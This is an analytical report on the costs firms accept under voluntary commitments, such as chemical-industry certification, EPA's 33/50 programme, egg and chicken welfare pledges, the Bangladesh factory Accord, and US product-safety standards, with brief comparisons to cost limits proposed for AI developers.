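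Members argued fiercely about certification. Some objected that the audits would be expensive during an economic downturn, and others feared that paperwork would replace ethics, but the majority accepted them. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), certification began in 2005, every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007, and each certificate lasted three years. The auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but the standard did not limit emissions.

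If a lack of inspection had been the main reason for poor results, members should have improved relative to other companies after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 in the published version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, and found no significant effect on accidents.

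The chemical industry modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard that Potoski and Prakash studied. The evidence on that standard is mixed, and their study is among the more favourable. Vidovic and colleagues summarise several other studies in their 2013 draft. Toffel (2006) found that certified facilities cut emissions more than uncertified ones, and Russo (2009) found that emissions fell further the longer a facility stayed certified. King and colleagues (2005) found that certification indicated effort on the management system but was not associated with lower emissions. Some earlier, enthusiastic studies relied on questionnaires, probably answered by the managers who had chosen to certify.

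These studies suggest that audits can help but are not enough to make companies pay for large reductions in pollution. An auditor can only enforce what a standard requires, and a company with an excellent system for reviewing its goals may still choose modest ones. King and Lenox thought voluntary standards also needed well-informed outsiders who could punish failure, as in the nuclear industry, where a federal regulator backed up the industry's own inspections.

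### The 33/50 programme and its hidden reward

A government agency can offer companies less regulatory scrutiny, which a trade association cannot. Innes and Sam found that members of the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 33/50 programme faced fewer inspections. The programme, launched in 1991, asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The EPA invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Members had to file a plan for reducing their emissions, and more than 82% included specific targets, but the EPA could not enforce them.

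Innes and Sam report that members cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59% between 1990 and 1996, while non-members cut theirs by 43%. Releases of other chemicals on the register fell by about 25%. The programme may not have caused all of the reductions in the 17 chemicals. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, already required companies to phase out two of them because they damage the ozone layer, and members might have cut more than other companies even without the programme.

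Because the targets counted from 1988, a company could take credit for cuts it had made before the programme existed. In Innes and Sam's sample of 325 manufacturers, the companies that joined had reduced their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for those that did not join. This does not support critics' suspicion that companies joined when they had already nearly reached the goal.

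Researchers disagree about how much of the later decline the programme caused. Khanna and Damon (1999) credited it with significant reductions. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that the effect disappears after allowing for changes over time that affected all companies. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), who left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, found that joining led to higher emissions. Innes and Sam also allowed for changes over time but concluded that the programme did reduce pollution. Because researchers disagree even on whether the programme raised or lowered pollution, the number of companies that joined is very weak evidence of how much they were willing to spend.

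The evidence on why companies joined is more consistent. Innes and Sam estimated that a recent enforcement action under the clean-air law made a company 12 percentage points more likely to join; about half the companies in the sample joined. After the programme started, the average number of enforcement actions rose more than two and a half times at non-members' plants, but by less than half at members' plants. Companies in trouble with regulators seem to have expected some benefit from joining, although the EPA had stated that it would bring no relief from normal enforcement.

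Fewer inspections and legal disputes could be valuable to a company. In one EPA region, recent enforcement actions had cost companies from very small sums to more than $130 million in penalties and remedies. The public could hardly reward members, because even researchers had trouble getting their names, and Innes and Sam found no sign that companies joined to attract green consumers. A company that did cut its emissions may simply have been spending money to avoid inspections and legal disputes. If regulators eased their scrutiny before checking the results, a company could have got some of that relief just by filing a plan.

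### Why a 5% cut in emissions is not a 5% cost

In their book *Reality Check* (2007), Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer compared 33/50 with six other programmes, all concerned with energy use or greenhouse gases. In a summary for the magazine *Resources*, they reported effects of between zero and 28%, with 33/50 having by far the largest.

| Programme | What participants were offered or threatened with | Estimated effect |
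|---|---|---|
| 33/50, United States | Public recognition, and apparently fewer inspections | Largest of the seven, but disputed |
| Keidanren plan, Japan | Threat of a tax or a cap on emissions | On track for its target, but unclear how much would have happened anyway |
| Climate change agreements, United Kingdom | Part of a package with an energy tax and emissions trading | Modest |
| Energy agreements, Denmark | Near-total rebate of green taxes for energy-intensive firms | 2–8% |
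| Climate declaration, German cement industry | Nothing at first, later government pressure | About the same progress as in the previous two decades |
| Climate Wise, United States | Free technical advice | Little or none |
| Home energy programmes, California | Advice to households | Several percent |

The energy programmes all had effects below 10%, typically close to 5%, which Morgenstern and Pizer describe as an apparent outer limit for programmes of this kind. Stronger incentives brought in many more participants but increased the effect on each only slightly.

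The 5% is a reduction in emissions or energy use, not a cost, so it is not evidence that firms will accept a 5% cost premium. Cutting energy use may save money. If energy makes up 4% of a factory's costs and the factory uses 5% less of it, total costs fall by 0.2% before the factory pays for any new equipment. If the equipment costs less per year than this saving, the cost premium is negative.

Denmark's agreements show how far the two percentages can differ. Participating firms had three years to carry out every energy-saving measure whose financial return met a set standard. In exchange, energy-intensive firms got back almost all of their green taxes, but a firm that broke the agreement had to repay the whole rebate. The estimated reduction was at most 8%, even though these firms received the rebate on top of the return on their investments.

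*The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2008) also looked for an effect on emissions, but it measured money directly, using confidential census data on what manufacturers spent on fuel and electricity. It examined Climate Wise and a federal register of voluntary greenhouse gas reports known as 1605(b). Companies in Climate Wise spent 3–5% more on electricity than similar companies for two years, after which the difference disappeared. Companies in 1605(b) spent 4–8% less on electricity for at least three years. Neither programme had a clear effect on fuel costs. The Climate Wise increase may not be a cost premium, because it is a percentage of the electricity bill alone and could mean that some companies replaced fuel with electricity.

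### What can be inferred about willingness to pay

The cost of legally required pollution control gives a sense of scale. In the US Census Bureau's surveys of abatement costs, manufacturers' yearly running costs for pollution control came to less than 1% of the value of the goods they shipped, although the share was higher in dirty industries such as chemicals and oil refining. If a typical manufacturer had raised this spending by a tenth to honour a voluntary pledge, the premium would have been less than 0.1% of its sales, which is within any of the percentage limits proposed for AI developers.

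Under the small-overhead threshold, members of Responsible Care should therefore have made at least a modest extra effort to cut pollution, but on average there is little sign that they did. This counts against the idea that firms adopt a measure simply because it is cheap. It is not a clean test, because the codes never specified how much to cut, so companies had no defined cost to accept or refuse. The cuts still available to a particular plant may also have cost much more than the average of those it had already made.

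The small number of resignations is equally hard to interpret. In Canada, where the association introduced outside verification in 1994, its vice president for Responsible Care said in 1998 that only one company had ever left over the cost of compliance. A footnote in the chapter by Moffet and colleagues also cites him for two departures over the programme, without giving cost as a reason for either. Members may have been willing to bear a real cost, but the companies most sensitive to cost had often never joined. Many small manufacturers of speciality chemicals belonged to a separate association, and one study that Moffet and colleagues cite found that the costs discouraged small companies from joining.

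In the United States, a company that did nothing to meet the standard could stay in the trade association for about 0.04% of its chemical sales and still benefit from the association's lobbying. Its continued membership shows that it was willing to pay that much, but not how much more it would have paid. The premium for the work itself could range from zero, for a company that counted its savings on office paper, to a substantial sum, for one that rebuilt a production line, and the membership list would show both as having adopted the same standard. Measuring willingness to pay requires a promise specific enough to have a known cost and a way for outsiders to check whether the company kept it.

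## Sourcing pledges with a known cost per unit: eggs, chicken and garment factories

When companies pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, economists can estimate how much the change adds to the cost of a dozen, and campaigners track which companies meet their announced deadlines. Restaurants and supermarkets have made similar pledges about chicken meat, and clothing brands about the safety of factories in Bangladesh. The food pledges concern animal welfare rather than safety, but like voluntary safety standards, they commit companies to a cost that competitors may avoid. In all three cases the company that signs is a buyer, so the cost falls first on its suppliers.

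### Cage-free eggs

In mid-2025, cage-free eggs cost American producers 19 cents more per dozen than eggs from caged hens, according to Good Ventures' *Crunch time for cage-free*, a newsletter for animal welfare advocates. *U.S. conventional egg cost of production and prices* (Ibarburu, 2026) estimates that ordinary eggs cost 76–79 cents a dozen to produce in early 2026, so the premium is about 25% of production cost. *Egg Cost Myths We Are No Longer Buying* (Wisner, 2025), written for the campaign group The Humane League, gives the same percentage. The 19 cents is 6% of the price of a $2.99 carton, and 15% of the $1.28 that American supermarkets were advertising for ordinary eggs in late March 2026, according to USDA's *Egg Markets Overview* (2026). A café that puts one egg in a $4 sandwich would pay 1.6 cents more, or 0.4% of the sandwich's price.

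Farmers have to pay upfront for cage-free equipment, which can cost over $40 per bird, according to Agriculture Dive. If each hen lays about 34 dozen eggs, as Ibarburu assumes for caged hens, the equipment costs 12 cents a dozen when spread over ten flocks, but 23 cents if buyers stop buying cage-free eggs after five. These figures exclude interest and don't deduct the price of new cages. Egg prices also vary by far more than the premium. Ibarburu puts the farm value of ordinary eggs at $7.40 a dozen in February 2025 and 22 cents in April 2026. Caputo et al. (2023) found that producers expected cage-free systems to bring in 8% more revenue but to cost at least 8–19% more, depending on the type of expense. Producers were more willing to convert under cost-plus contracts, in which the buyer pays the cost of production plus an agreed margin.

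Shoppers often pay a premium much larger than 19 cents. When Good Ventures checked, Target's cheapest cage-free eggs in Chicago cost $4.69, which was $1.70 more than its cheapest caged eggs and a pass-through of almost 900%. Other chains charged between $1 and $2.50 extra. In Michigan, which bans the sale of eggs from caged hens, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as its cheapest caged eggs in Chicago. According to the newsletter, supermarkets that sell both kinds treat cage-free eggs as a luxury and take a larger margin on them, whereas in Michigan cage-free eggs are the basic option and organic or pasture-raised eggs are the luxury. The comparison covers only a few chains at one moment, and it doesn't show whether Target, its suppliers or its customers bore the extra 19 cents in Michigan.

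If the explanation is right, keeping the pledge costs a supermarket more than the production premium. Suppose a supermarket charges the Chicago prices, 30% of the eggs it sells are cage-free, and it pays its suppliers 19 cents a dozen more for those. If it then stops selling caged eggs and charges everyone $2.99, it loses $1.70 on each dozen it used to sell at the higher price and 19 cents on each of the others, an average of 64 cents a dozen. A restaurant chain that never charged extra for cage-free eggs loses only the 19 cents.

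### Who kept the egg pledges

By July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due in 2024 or earlier, up from 89% in the previous year's report, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025). The count covers 1,147 companies (*92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, Food Processing). It comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a network of campaign groups that want the pledges to succeed, and it gives a small café chain the same weight as a supermarket. If nine restaurants that each use a million eggs a year kept their pledges and a supermarket that sells 100 million broke its own, the fulfilment rate would be 90%, but the kept pledges would cover only 8% of the eggs. When Betts announced the figure for the alliance, a reader raised this problem and also pointed out that the latest count ran to July and the previous one only to April.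 Betts replied that an April count would also have shown an increase.

The 92% excludes pledges due in 2025, which included those of several of America's largest grocers. Walmart was the first to back away from its pledge, blaming customers and suppliers, and Kroger followed. Target cited high prices and bird flu. Ahold Delhaize, another supermarket group, had already postponed its deadline by seven years. Albertsons and the hotel company Marriott kept reporting progress but removed the promise to reach 100%. In May 2025 the frozen-food chain Iceland became the first supermarket in Britain to drop its cage-free pledge, according to The Humane League UK, and another chain, Farmfoods, also reneged. By 2026 the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A was calling its end-of-year deadline "uncertain", Fox News reported.

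Bird flu is a weak excuse for not meeting cage-free egg pledges. Good Ventures points out that the supply of caged eggs fell more than the supply of cage-free eggs. It also cites a survey of the largest American producers, in which 49% expected no cage-free shortage in 2025 or 2026 and another 48% expected only brief ones.

Meanwhile McDonald's, Starbucks, Costco and Amazon had finished the change. So had most American food manufacturers with pledges, including PepsiCo and Hershey, although The Humane League's *Did These Companies Keep Their Promises?* (2026) found that some had removed their policies or stopped reporting. Grocers seem to have retreated more often than manufacturers and restaurants, which fits their larger loss of 64 cents a dozen, compared with 19. But Costco and Amazon are exceptions, and the well-known companies named here are not a representative sample.

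State laws make it harder to tell how much of the shift to cage-free eggs came from company pledges. The Humane League counts ten states that ban producing or selling eggs from caged hens, and Good Ventures counted seven in which supermarkets cannot sell them. Walmart, Kroger, Target and the other large companies that fell behind on their pledges were still using at least 25% cage-free eggs, perhaps mainly because of these laws. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 13% to 45% in a decade, but nobody has worked out how much of that increase the laws caused. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* raises the same difficulty for Europe, where the EU banned the barest cages from 2012. The state laws have not been entirely dependable either, since in 2025 Nevada delayed its ban by 120 days and Arizona by seven years.

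### What the chicken pledge costs

The Better Chicken Commitment, called the European Chicken Commitment on the continent, covers birds raised for meat. Royal Holloway (2022), a British university that adopted it, promised to buy chicken only from farms that keep at most 30 kg of birds per square metre and use breeds with better welfare, which in practice grow more slowly. The birds must also have natural light, perches and things to peck, and slaughterhouses must stun them with gas (Poultry World, *Economics of slow growing broilers*). Most companies that signed set a 2026 deadline.

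Gittins, Douglas and Townsend (2024) estimate in *Costs and implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU* that the standard adds 21.9% to the cost of raising a bird and 37.5% to the cost of a kilogram of meat. The poultry processors' association AVEC commissioned the report from the consultancy ADAS. Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system* estimates average increases of 18.5% on the farm and 19.4% per kilogram of meat across six countries. According to Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment*, the Wageningen researchers wanted to provide an independent view after earlier industry-commissioned work. Wageningen had previously estimated 17–22% for Dutch farms in a study for the campaign coalition Eurogroup for Animals.

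The industry and its critics thus nearly agree about the extra cost on the farm, and most of their disagreement is about the extra cost per kilogram of meat. Gittins and colleagues expect a slower-growing bird to yield 11.3% less meat for its weight, which raises the premium from 21.9% to 37.5%. They also divide only the farm cost by the amount of meat, while Wageningen includes slaughter and processing, so the extra cost is a smaller percentage of the total. The two studies also assume different growth rates. The ADAS chicken takes 51 days to reach its final weight instead of 40, and the Wageningen one takes 49 instead of 42.

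Campaigners and producers have both criticised the ADAS figure. In *Mitigating economic and environmental impacts is critical to delivering better welfare* (2024), Compassion in Food Business objects that the figure leaves out ways to reduce the cost. The German trade association ZDG wanted to add the cost of running hatcheries, feed mills and slaughterhouses below capacity, which would bring the total to 54.2%, according to Poultry World's *Transition to European Chicken Commitment has a major impact*.

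### The exit of eight restaurant groups

In February 2026, eight groups that own or franchise 18 restaurant brands in Britain, including KFC, Burger King, Nando's and Wagamama, left the commitment together. They founded the Sustainable Chicken Forum, which promises to keep improving welfare but does not require slower-growing breeds. UKHospitality's *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress* gives their reasons: slower-growing chickens would cause 24.4% more greenhouse gas emissions, and a switch across Europe could reduce poultry production by up to 44%, at a time when demand was rising and bird flu had already cut supply. The statement does not give higher costs as a reason, though it mentions the need for an "affordable" supply.

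Both percentages come from the ADAS report. The 44% is the fall in meat per square metre of shed. The report estimates that total output from the affected farms would fall by 41% if nobody built new sheds, and that €8.24 billion of new buildings would prevent this. Spread over 25 years, that cost is about 4 cents per kilogram of meat before interest. Paying for sheds is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than getting permission to build them, and the forum complains that British planning authorities often refuse permission.

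Animal welfare groups told Nation.Cymru that major food firms' decision to leave the chicken pledge was "about money and nothing else" (*Animal welfare row erupts as major food firms exit science-backed chicken pledge*). The Humane League UK's *Sustaining Suffering* puts the increase in emissions at 11%, the same as Wageningen's figure, and the cost to the average British shopper at 46 pence a week. Waddell (2026), in *NGOs call out companies for backtracking on Better Chicken Commitments*, reports that three charities reminded the companies in an open letter that they could have asked for more time.

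Whether slower-growing chickens cause more emissions than ordinary ones depends heavily on what the birds eat. In an earlier project, Greenwell, Wageningen University & Research found that slower-growing chickens with a Dutch welfare label caused 3% lower emissions per kilogram of live weight. Their feed contained less soy, some of which grows on recently cleared forest land. When the soy came from North America, ordinary chickens had the lower emissions, by 23%.

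The companies had made little progress on switching to slower-growing breeds before they left. Only 0.7% of KFC's chickens were slower-growing, according to Burrows's *Losing hope for happier chickens as ‘big 8’ walk out of agreement*. AgTechNavigator's *Study shows rise in feed and water needs with Better Chicken Commitment* (2024) reported that, of 85 companies Compassion in World Farming tracked in 2024, only the Norwegian producer Norsk Kylling met the whole standard for all its chicken. The British supermarket Waitrose has since met it for its own brand. Leaving as a group also made it harder for campaigners to single out any one of the eight.

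British buyers were much readier to give chickens more space than to switch to slower-growing breeds. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates (2026), in *THL UK’s reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, estimate that about 80% of British production now keeps to 30 kg per square metre, compared with a norm of 38 kg in 2017. Slower-growing breeds rose only from 4–5% to about 10%. It is not clear that extra space costs less. In Wageningen's figures for the Netherlands, the standard adds 20.9 cents per kilogram of live weight. Housing and labour, the costs that rise with extra space, account for 10.1 cents of this, and feed for the slower-growing birds accounts for 6.8. These figures may overstate the cost of space relative to breed, because the British change was smaller (Dutch farms start from 42 kg) and slower-growing birds also yield less meat. Even so, many supermarkets that had not signed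 the commitment paid for the extra space, while companies that had signed it refused to change the breed.

### Why the egg pledges lasted longer

On the farm, the premium that most companies accepted was at least as large as the one that the restaurant groups refused.

| Product and source | Ordinary cost | Extra cost | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, per dozen, on the farm (Good Ventures, Ibarburu) | 76–79 US cents | 19 | About 25% |
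| Chicken, per kg live weight, on the farm (Wageningen) | 104.3 euro cents | 19.3 | 18.5% |
| Chicken, per bird, on the farm (Gittins and colleagues) | 273.7 euro cents | 60.0 | 21.9% |
| Chicken, per kg of meat (Wageningen) | 237.4 euro cents | 46.2 | 19.4% |
| Chicken, per kg of meat (Gittins and colleagues) | 201.8 euro cents | 75.6 | 37.5% |

A fixed limit on the percentage increase in unit cost that firms will accept would explain the outcomes only if the industry's estimate per kilogram of meat is right and the limit is between 25% and 37.5%. That range is far above the 3%, 5% or 10% that people suggest for AI.

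The premium as a share of the buyer's total revenue may better explain which firms dropped their pledges. Suppose, using invented shares, that a burger chain spends 2% of its revenue on eggs and a fried chicken chain spends 20% on chicken. If their suppliers raised prices by the percentages in the table, the burger chain would pay an extra 0.5% of revenue. The chicken chain would pay an extra 3.9% on Wageningen's estimate, or 7.5% on the industry's, which could be most of its profit. This would explain why KFC and Nando's left, but it explains Wagamama's exit less well and doesn't explain why supermarkets broke their egg pledges.

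Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates, whose organisation campaigned for both pledges, give several other reasons. Campaigns against cages began in the 1960s, and since 2004 the EU has required egg producers to label how they keep their hens, but chicken has no such label. In their survey of 754 people in Britain, 83% considered chicken welfare important when shopping but only 37% said they knew about fast-growing breeds. The chicken commitment also has six criteria, while the egg pledge has one, and some companies found they didn't know where their chicken came from. These campaigners are explaining their own setback, so they have some reason to prefer causes that more campaigning could fix.

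Dutch supermarkets show that the cost of slower-growing chicken need not be prohibitive. In 2013 they agreed with farmers and processors to replace ordinary chicken with a slightly better "Chicken of Tomorrow". The Dutch competition authority (ACM) objected in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* that shoppers did not value the small improvements enough to justify the higher price. The supermarkets then improved their chicken separately, under pressure from campaigners and with the help of a label that shoppers trusted. By 2020 virtually all the chicken they sold exceeded the abandoned standard, according to ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*. A year later every Dutch supermarket promised that all its fresh chicken would have at least one star on that label by the end of 2023, according to Wageningen University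 & Research's *Five questions about chicken meat in supermarkets* (2021).

At 2017 prices, one-star chicken cost 44% more to produce on the farm than ordinary chicken and 78% more per kilogram of breast fillet. The Greenwell researchers found that farmers earned about the same from either kind because consumers paid more. *Consumers prioritize price over sustainability in food choices* (Vakblad Voedingsindustrie, 2024) quotes an ING economist as saying that shoppers choose by price "unless there is no other choice". The supermarkets had removed the cheaper choice, as with eggs in Michigan.

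Dutch supermarkets made this change without a law requiring it, so a ban is not essential. Supply was also a solvable problem in the Netherlands, where 40–45% of chickens were already slow-growing by 2021, after years of gradual change. Unlike the British restaurants, the Dutch supermarkets had a label that customers could see and competitors who were all making the same change. But the Dutch promise covers only fresh chicken in supermarkets, and a restaurant chain whose customers never see a label might still have to absorb most of the premium.

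### Repairs to garment factories in Bangladesh

Clothing brands faced a mostly one-off cost in buildings they did not own. In 2013 the Rana Plaza factory complex in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. H&M, Primark and other European companies then voluntarily signed a legally binding agreement with trade unions, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, according to *Five Years After Rana Plaza* by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

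*Beyond Rana Plaza* cites estimates that the necessary repairs might cost more than $3 billion, or about $700,000 for each of the country's 4,296 exporting factories. If the factories export 6 billion garments a year (a round number for illustration) and spread the cost over five years, it adds 10 cents per garment. For a shirt that leaves the factory at $5 and sells in a shop for $25, that is 2% of the factory price and 0.4% of the shop price.

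The brands had promised to help their suppliers pay, through higher prices, cheap loans or direct payments, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020). But neither agreement firmly obliged them to fund particular repairs, and the cost greatly exceeded the money committed, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017) found. The Accord also arranged for the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, to provide loans that factories would have to repay. Factory owners, who had not written the standard, therefore seem to have borne much of the cost, and a brand could sign the Accord while absorbing very little of it.

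Factory owners paid for repairs because refusing meant losing every Accord member as a buyer at once. Members had to stop buying from any supplier that would not make repairs, and by 2018 the Accord had cut off 96 factories for this reason, according to Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*. In terms of the break-even condition, avoiding this sanction was worth more to most owners than the repairs cost. Keeping the contracts was also a commercial benefit, since members of both the Accord and the Alliance had committed to keep buying from Bangladesh.

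Inspectors for the Accord found more than 80,000 hazards in 1,106 factories (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Bangladesh Accord reports on factories inspections*). Anner reports that 961 factories had fixed at least 85% of the problems found in their first inspections, including 795 that had fixed at least 90%. Fifty factories were so structurally weak that workers had to leave until repairs were finished. But progress was slower than planned. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Determining the True Cost of Remediating Bangladesh's RMG Sector* (2017) found that the great majority of factories in the industry still had major faults. The two groups had inspected only about 1,700 factories, and many others did not supply their members.

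These figures don't show whether the binding agreement achieved more than its rival. Researchers writing for LSE Blogs surveyed 1,500 workers and interviewed 152 factory managers, 81% of whom named better safety as the industry's most important change since the collapse. The researchers could not separate the effects of the Accord and the Alliance because many factories supplied members of both. Without a comparison group, such a survey also cannot separate the effects of the two programs from those of the government's work, or from improvements owners would have made anyway after so many deaths.

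Ten years after the collapse, factory buildings were much safer and most factories had an established culture of health and safety, according to BIGD's *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023). Wages, a recurring cost that the safety agreements did not cover, were still among the lowest in the world.

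## Product safety under the threat of regulation

Factory owners in Bangladesh paid for repairs because their buyers would otherwise have left. American makers of household products are more likely to fear a federal safety rule, and US law gives them an unusually clear way to avoid one. Under the U.S. Code (2013), the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates most household products, "shall rely upon" a voluntary standard instead of imposing its own if the voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and firms are likely to comply with it substantially. Congress introduced this requirement in 1981, according to a federal regulation reproduced by Chan Robles. Under a related section of the law published by GovInfo, the agency must stop work on a rule it has already started writing if someone submits a voluntary standard that meets both conditions.

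An industry can therefore save money by writing a standard just strict enough for the agency to accept. Suppose a federal rule would add $50 to the cost of a product and a voluntary standard would add $10. If the agency accepts the voluntary standard, makers save $40 on every unit. A firm that ignores the standard also saves the other $10, provided enough competitors comply to prevent the rule. This is the theory of forestalling a law, except that here the statute sets out what firms have to do to forestall the rule.

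It is often unclear whether firms have complied with voluntary safety standards. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a 2012 report by Congress's audit office, found that nobody routinely tracks compliance, although people in industry generally consider it high. To impose a rule, the CPSC must find that the voluntary standard is inadequate or that too few firms will follow it. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that a less burdensome requirement would not be enough.

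### Two standards for portable generators

People who run a portable generator in a house or garage can die from the carbon monoxide in its exhaust. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023) counts at least 1,332 such deaths in the United States between 2004 and 2021. In 2006 the agency announced that it was considering a rule, and in November 2016 it proposed limits that would have cut emissions by about 75% for the smallest generators and 90% for the largest.

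The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) began drafting its own carbon monoxide requirements in late 2016 and published them in April 2018, in its G300 standard. UL, a safety testing organisation, had published a stricter standard, UL 2201, three months earlier. Both require a sensor that switches the generator off when carbon monoxide builds up, but only UL 2201 also limits how much the engine produces.

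| | G300 | UL 2201 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on carbon monoxide emitted | None | 150 grams per hour |
| Shutoff level, average over 10 minutes | 400 parts per million | 150 parts per million |
| Shutoff level, single reading | 800 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Deaths prevented in simulations | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Generators complying in 2022, CPSC estimate | 30% | 5% |

The figures for deaths come from about 140,000 computer simulations, in which the CPSC and another federal agency recreated 511 real deaths. If every generator had met G300, 69 of those people would still have died. *Generate Action Save Portable Generators*, by the manufacturer Champion Power Equipment, puts G300's effectiveness at 98.3% and describes compliance as "overwhelming". The agency's lower estimate of effectiveness may still be too high, because the simulations assume that the sensor always works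 and include few generators running outdoors, where wind can keep the gas away from the sensor while the gas drifts into a house.

In 2023 the CPSC proposed a new rule that combined UL's limits with G300's requirements for a durable, tamper-resistant shutoff. The agency estimated that redesign, testing and manufacturing would add an average of $53.38 to the cost of each generator that had to change, or about 5% of the average price of $1,000. It gives a lower premium of roughly 3%, based on a cost of $34.22, because it discounted costs that fall later in a 30-year period. Discounting is appropriate for comparing costs with future benefits, but it understates what a maker spends on each generator when building it.

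The percentage also depends on the size of the generator. CPSC staff found average prices of $436 for the smallest class and $2,065 for the largest. If the extra cost is the same for every size, the premium is 12% in the smallest class, less than 3% in the largest, and more than a third for the cheapest model on sale, at $149. The agency expects a rule based on G300 alone to cost less because it would not require a cleaner engine.

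PGMA reported that over 68% of the generators its members shipped met G300's shutoff requirement at the end of 2022, while the CPSC estimated that 30% of the whole market did. Both figures could be right if members made 44% of all generators and nobody else complied, since 68% of 44% is 30%. If members' share is larger, the agency's estimate is too low. But the CPSC calculated that the benefits of its proposed rule would be more than three times the costs even if 80% of generators already met G300.

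Three large manufacturers told the agency that most or all of their models met G300. Most models from small foreign manufacturers met neither standard. Free-riding would explain this, because ten of the 110 manufacturers account for about 70% of sales and a small importer's compliance would hardly affect the agency's decision. Cost would explain it too, at least for importers that sell the cheapest generators.

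Generator makers argued that the law obliged the CPSC to rely on G300, according to Power Progress' *Portable gen-set makers concerned about proposed CO rulemaking*. The agency replied that G300 was less effective than UL 2201 and did not limit emissions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Product Safety Proposed Rules Withdrawn* (2025) lists several proposals that the CPSC withdrew that year, but the generator rule is not among them.

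### Table saws that stop on contact with skin

Stephen Gass invented a table saw that sends a weak electrical signal through its blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so a finger touching the blade changes the signal and triggers a brake. The blade stops and drops below the table within a few milliseconds, usually leaving a small cut instead of an amputation. Gass first offered the invention to established manufacturers, but they did not adopt it. In 2003 he and his colleagues petitioned the CPSC to require this kind of protection on all table saws, which would have created a large market for their patents. His company, SawStop, began selling its own saws in 2004.

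The industry's voluntary standard took a cheaper approach. Since 2010 it has required a new type of removable blade guard and a riving knife, a metal plate behind the blade that keeps the cut wood from pinching it. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) cites an industry estimate that 80% of the small, portable bench saws sold in 2017 had both. Yet hospital emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries in both 2010 and 2021. Users often take the guard off to see the cut better. In the industry's review of accidents, more than half of the people injured on saws with the new guard had removed it.

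Some evidence suggests that the guards help. A CPSC study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk was about seven times higher on saws that did not meet the standard. But the study covered only one year, and people who bought the newer saws may have been more careful. The agency gave more weight to the lack of any decline in injuries. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' association, maintains in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that voluntary standards are working.

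SawStop and the manufacturers gave very different estimates of what the brake would cost.

| Cost | SawStop's estimate | Other manufacturers' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra parts per saw | $58 | $74 (one firm) |
| Redesign and retooling | $200,000–700,000 for the first model of a type | $2–10 million per manufacturer |
| Increase in the price of a bench saw | At most $150 | $100–800 |

Using both sides' figures, the CPSC estimated an added cost of $193 to $651 per bench saw in 2021 dollars. It describes $651 as the inflation-adjusted midpoint of the manufacturers' range, but adjusting that midpoint by the factor it used for the $800 figure gives only about $564. Bench saws make up 79% of the market and sell for $129 to $1,499. The low estimate is 13% of the price of the most expensive bench saw and 150% of the price of the cheapest.

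The agency assumed that customers would pay the whole increase and that table saw sales would fall by 17–50%, even though every manufacturer would have to follow the same rule. A firm that raised its prices alone could lose more sales. The agency's cost estimates also leave out royalties because it treats them as a transfer between companies, but they are a cost to a manufacturer that has to license the brake from a competitor.

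As a share of company revenue, however, the premium would be tiny. The CPSC believes that table saws bring in less than 1% of revenue at five of the largest manufacturers, including Bosch and Makita. A brake that added 50% to the price of every saw would cost such a company less than 0.5% of its revenue. The share of revenue seemed to help explain which restaurant groups abandoned their chicken pledge, but saw manufacturers did not adopt the brake even though the share was so small. A restaurant that specialises in chicken has to keep selling it, whereas a tool company can stop making saws that lose money.

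Patents kept out at least one firm that was willing to pay for added safety. Bosch introduced the REAXX, a saw that used a small explosive charge to push the blade below the table without damaging it. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which ruled in January 2017 that Bosch had infringed two patents, and the commission banned imports of the saw. A federal requirement therefore looked like "a huge boon" to SawStop, as Fine Homebuilding's *CPSC Proposes New Safety Rule for Tablesaws* (2017) put it. Two of SawStop's patents have since expired, and the Felder Group now offers a different system, but only on a saw that costs more than $25,000.

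Fear of lawsuits could have encouraged or discouraged adoption. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a $1.5 million award to a man injured on a Ryobi saw that lacked such a brake. A manufacturer could avoid similar claims by fitting the brake to every saw, but fitting it to only one model would show that the technology was practical and make the manufacturer's other saws harder to defend in court.

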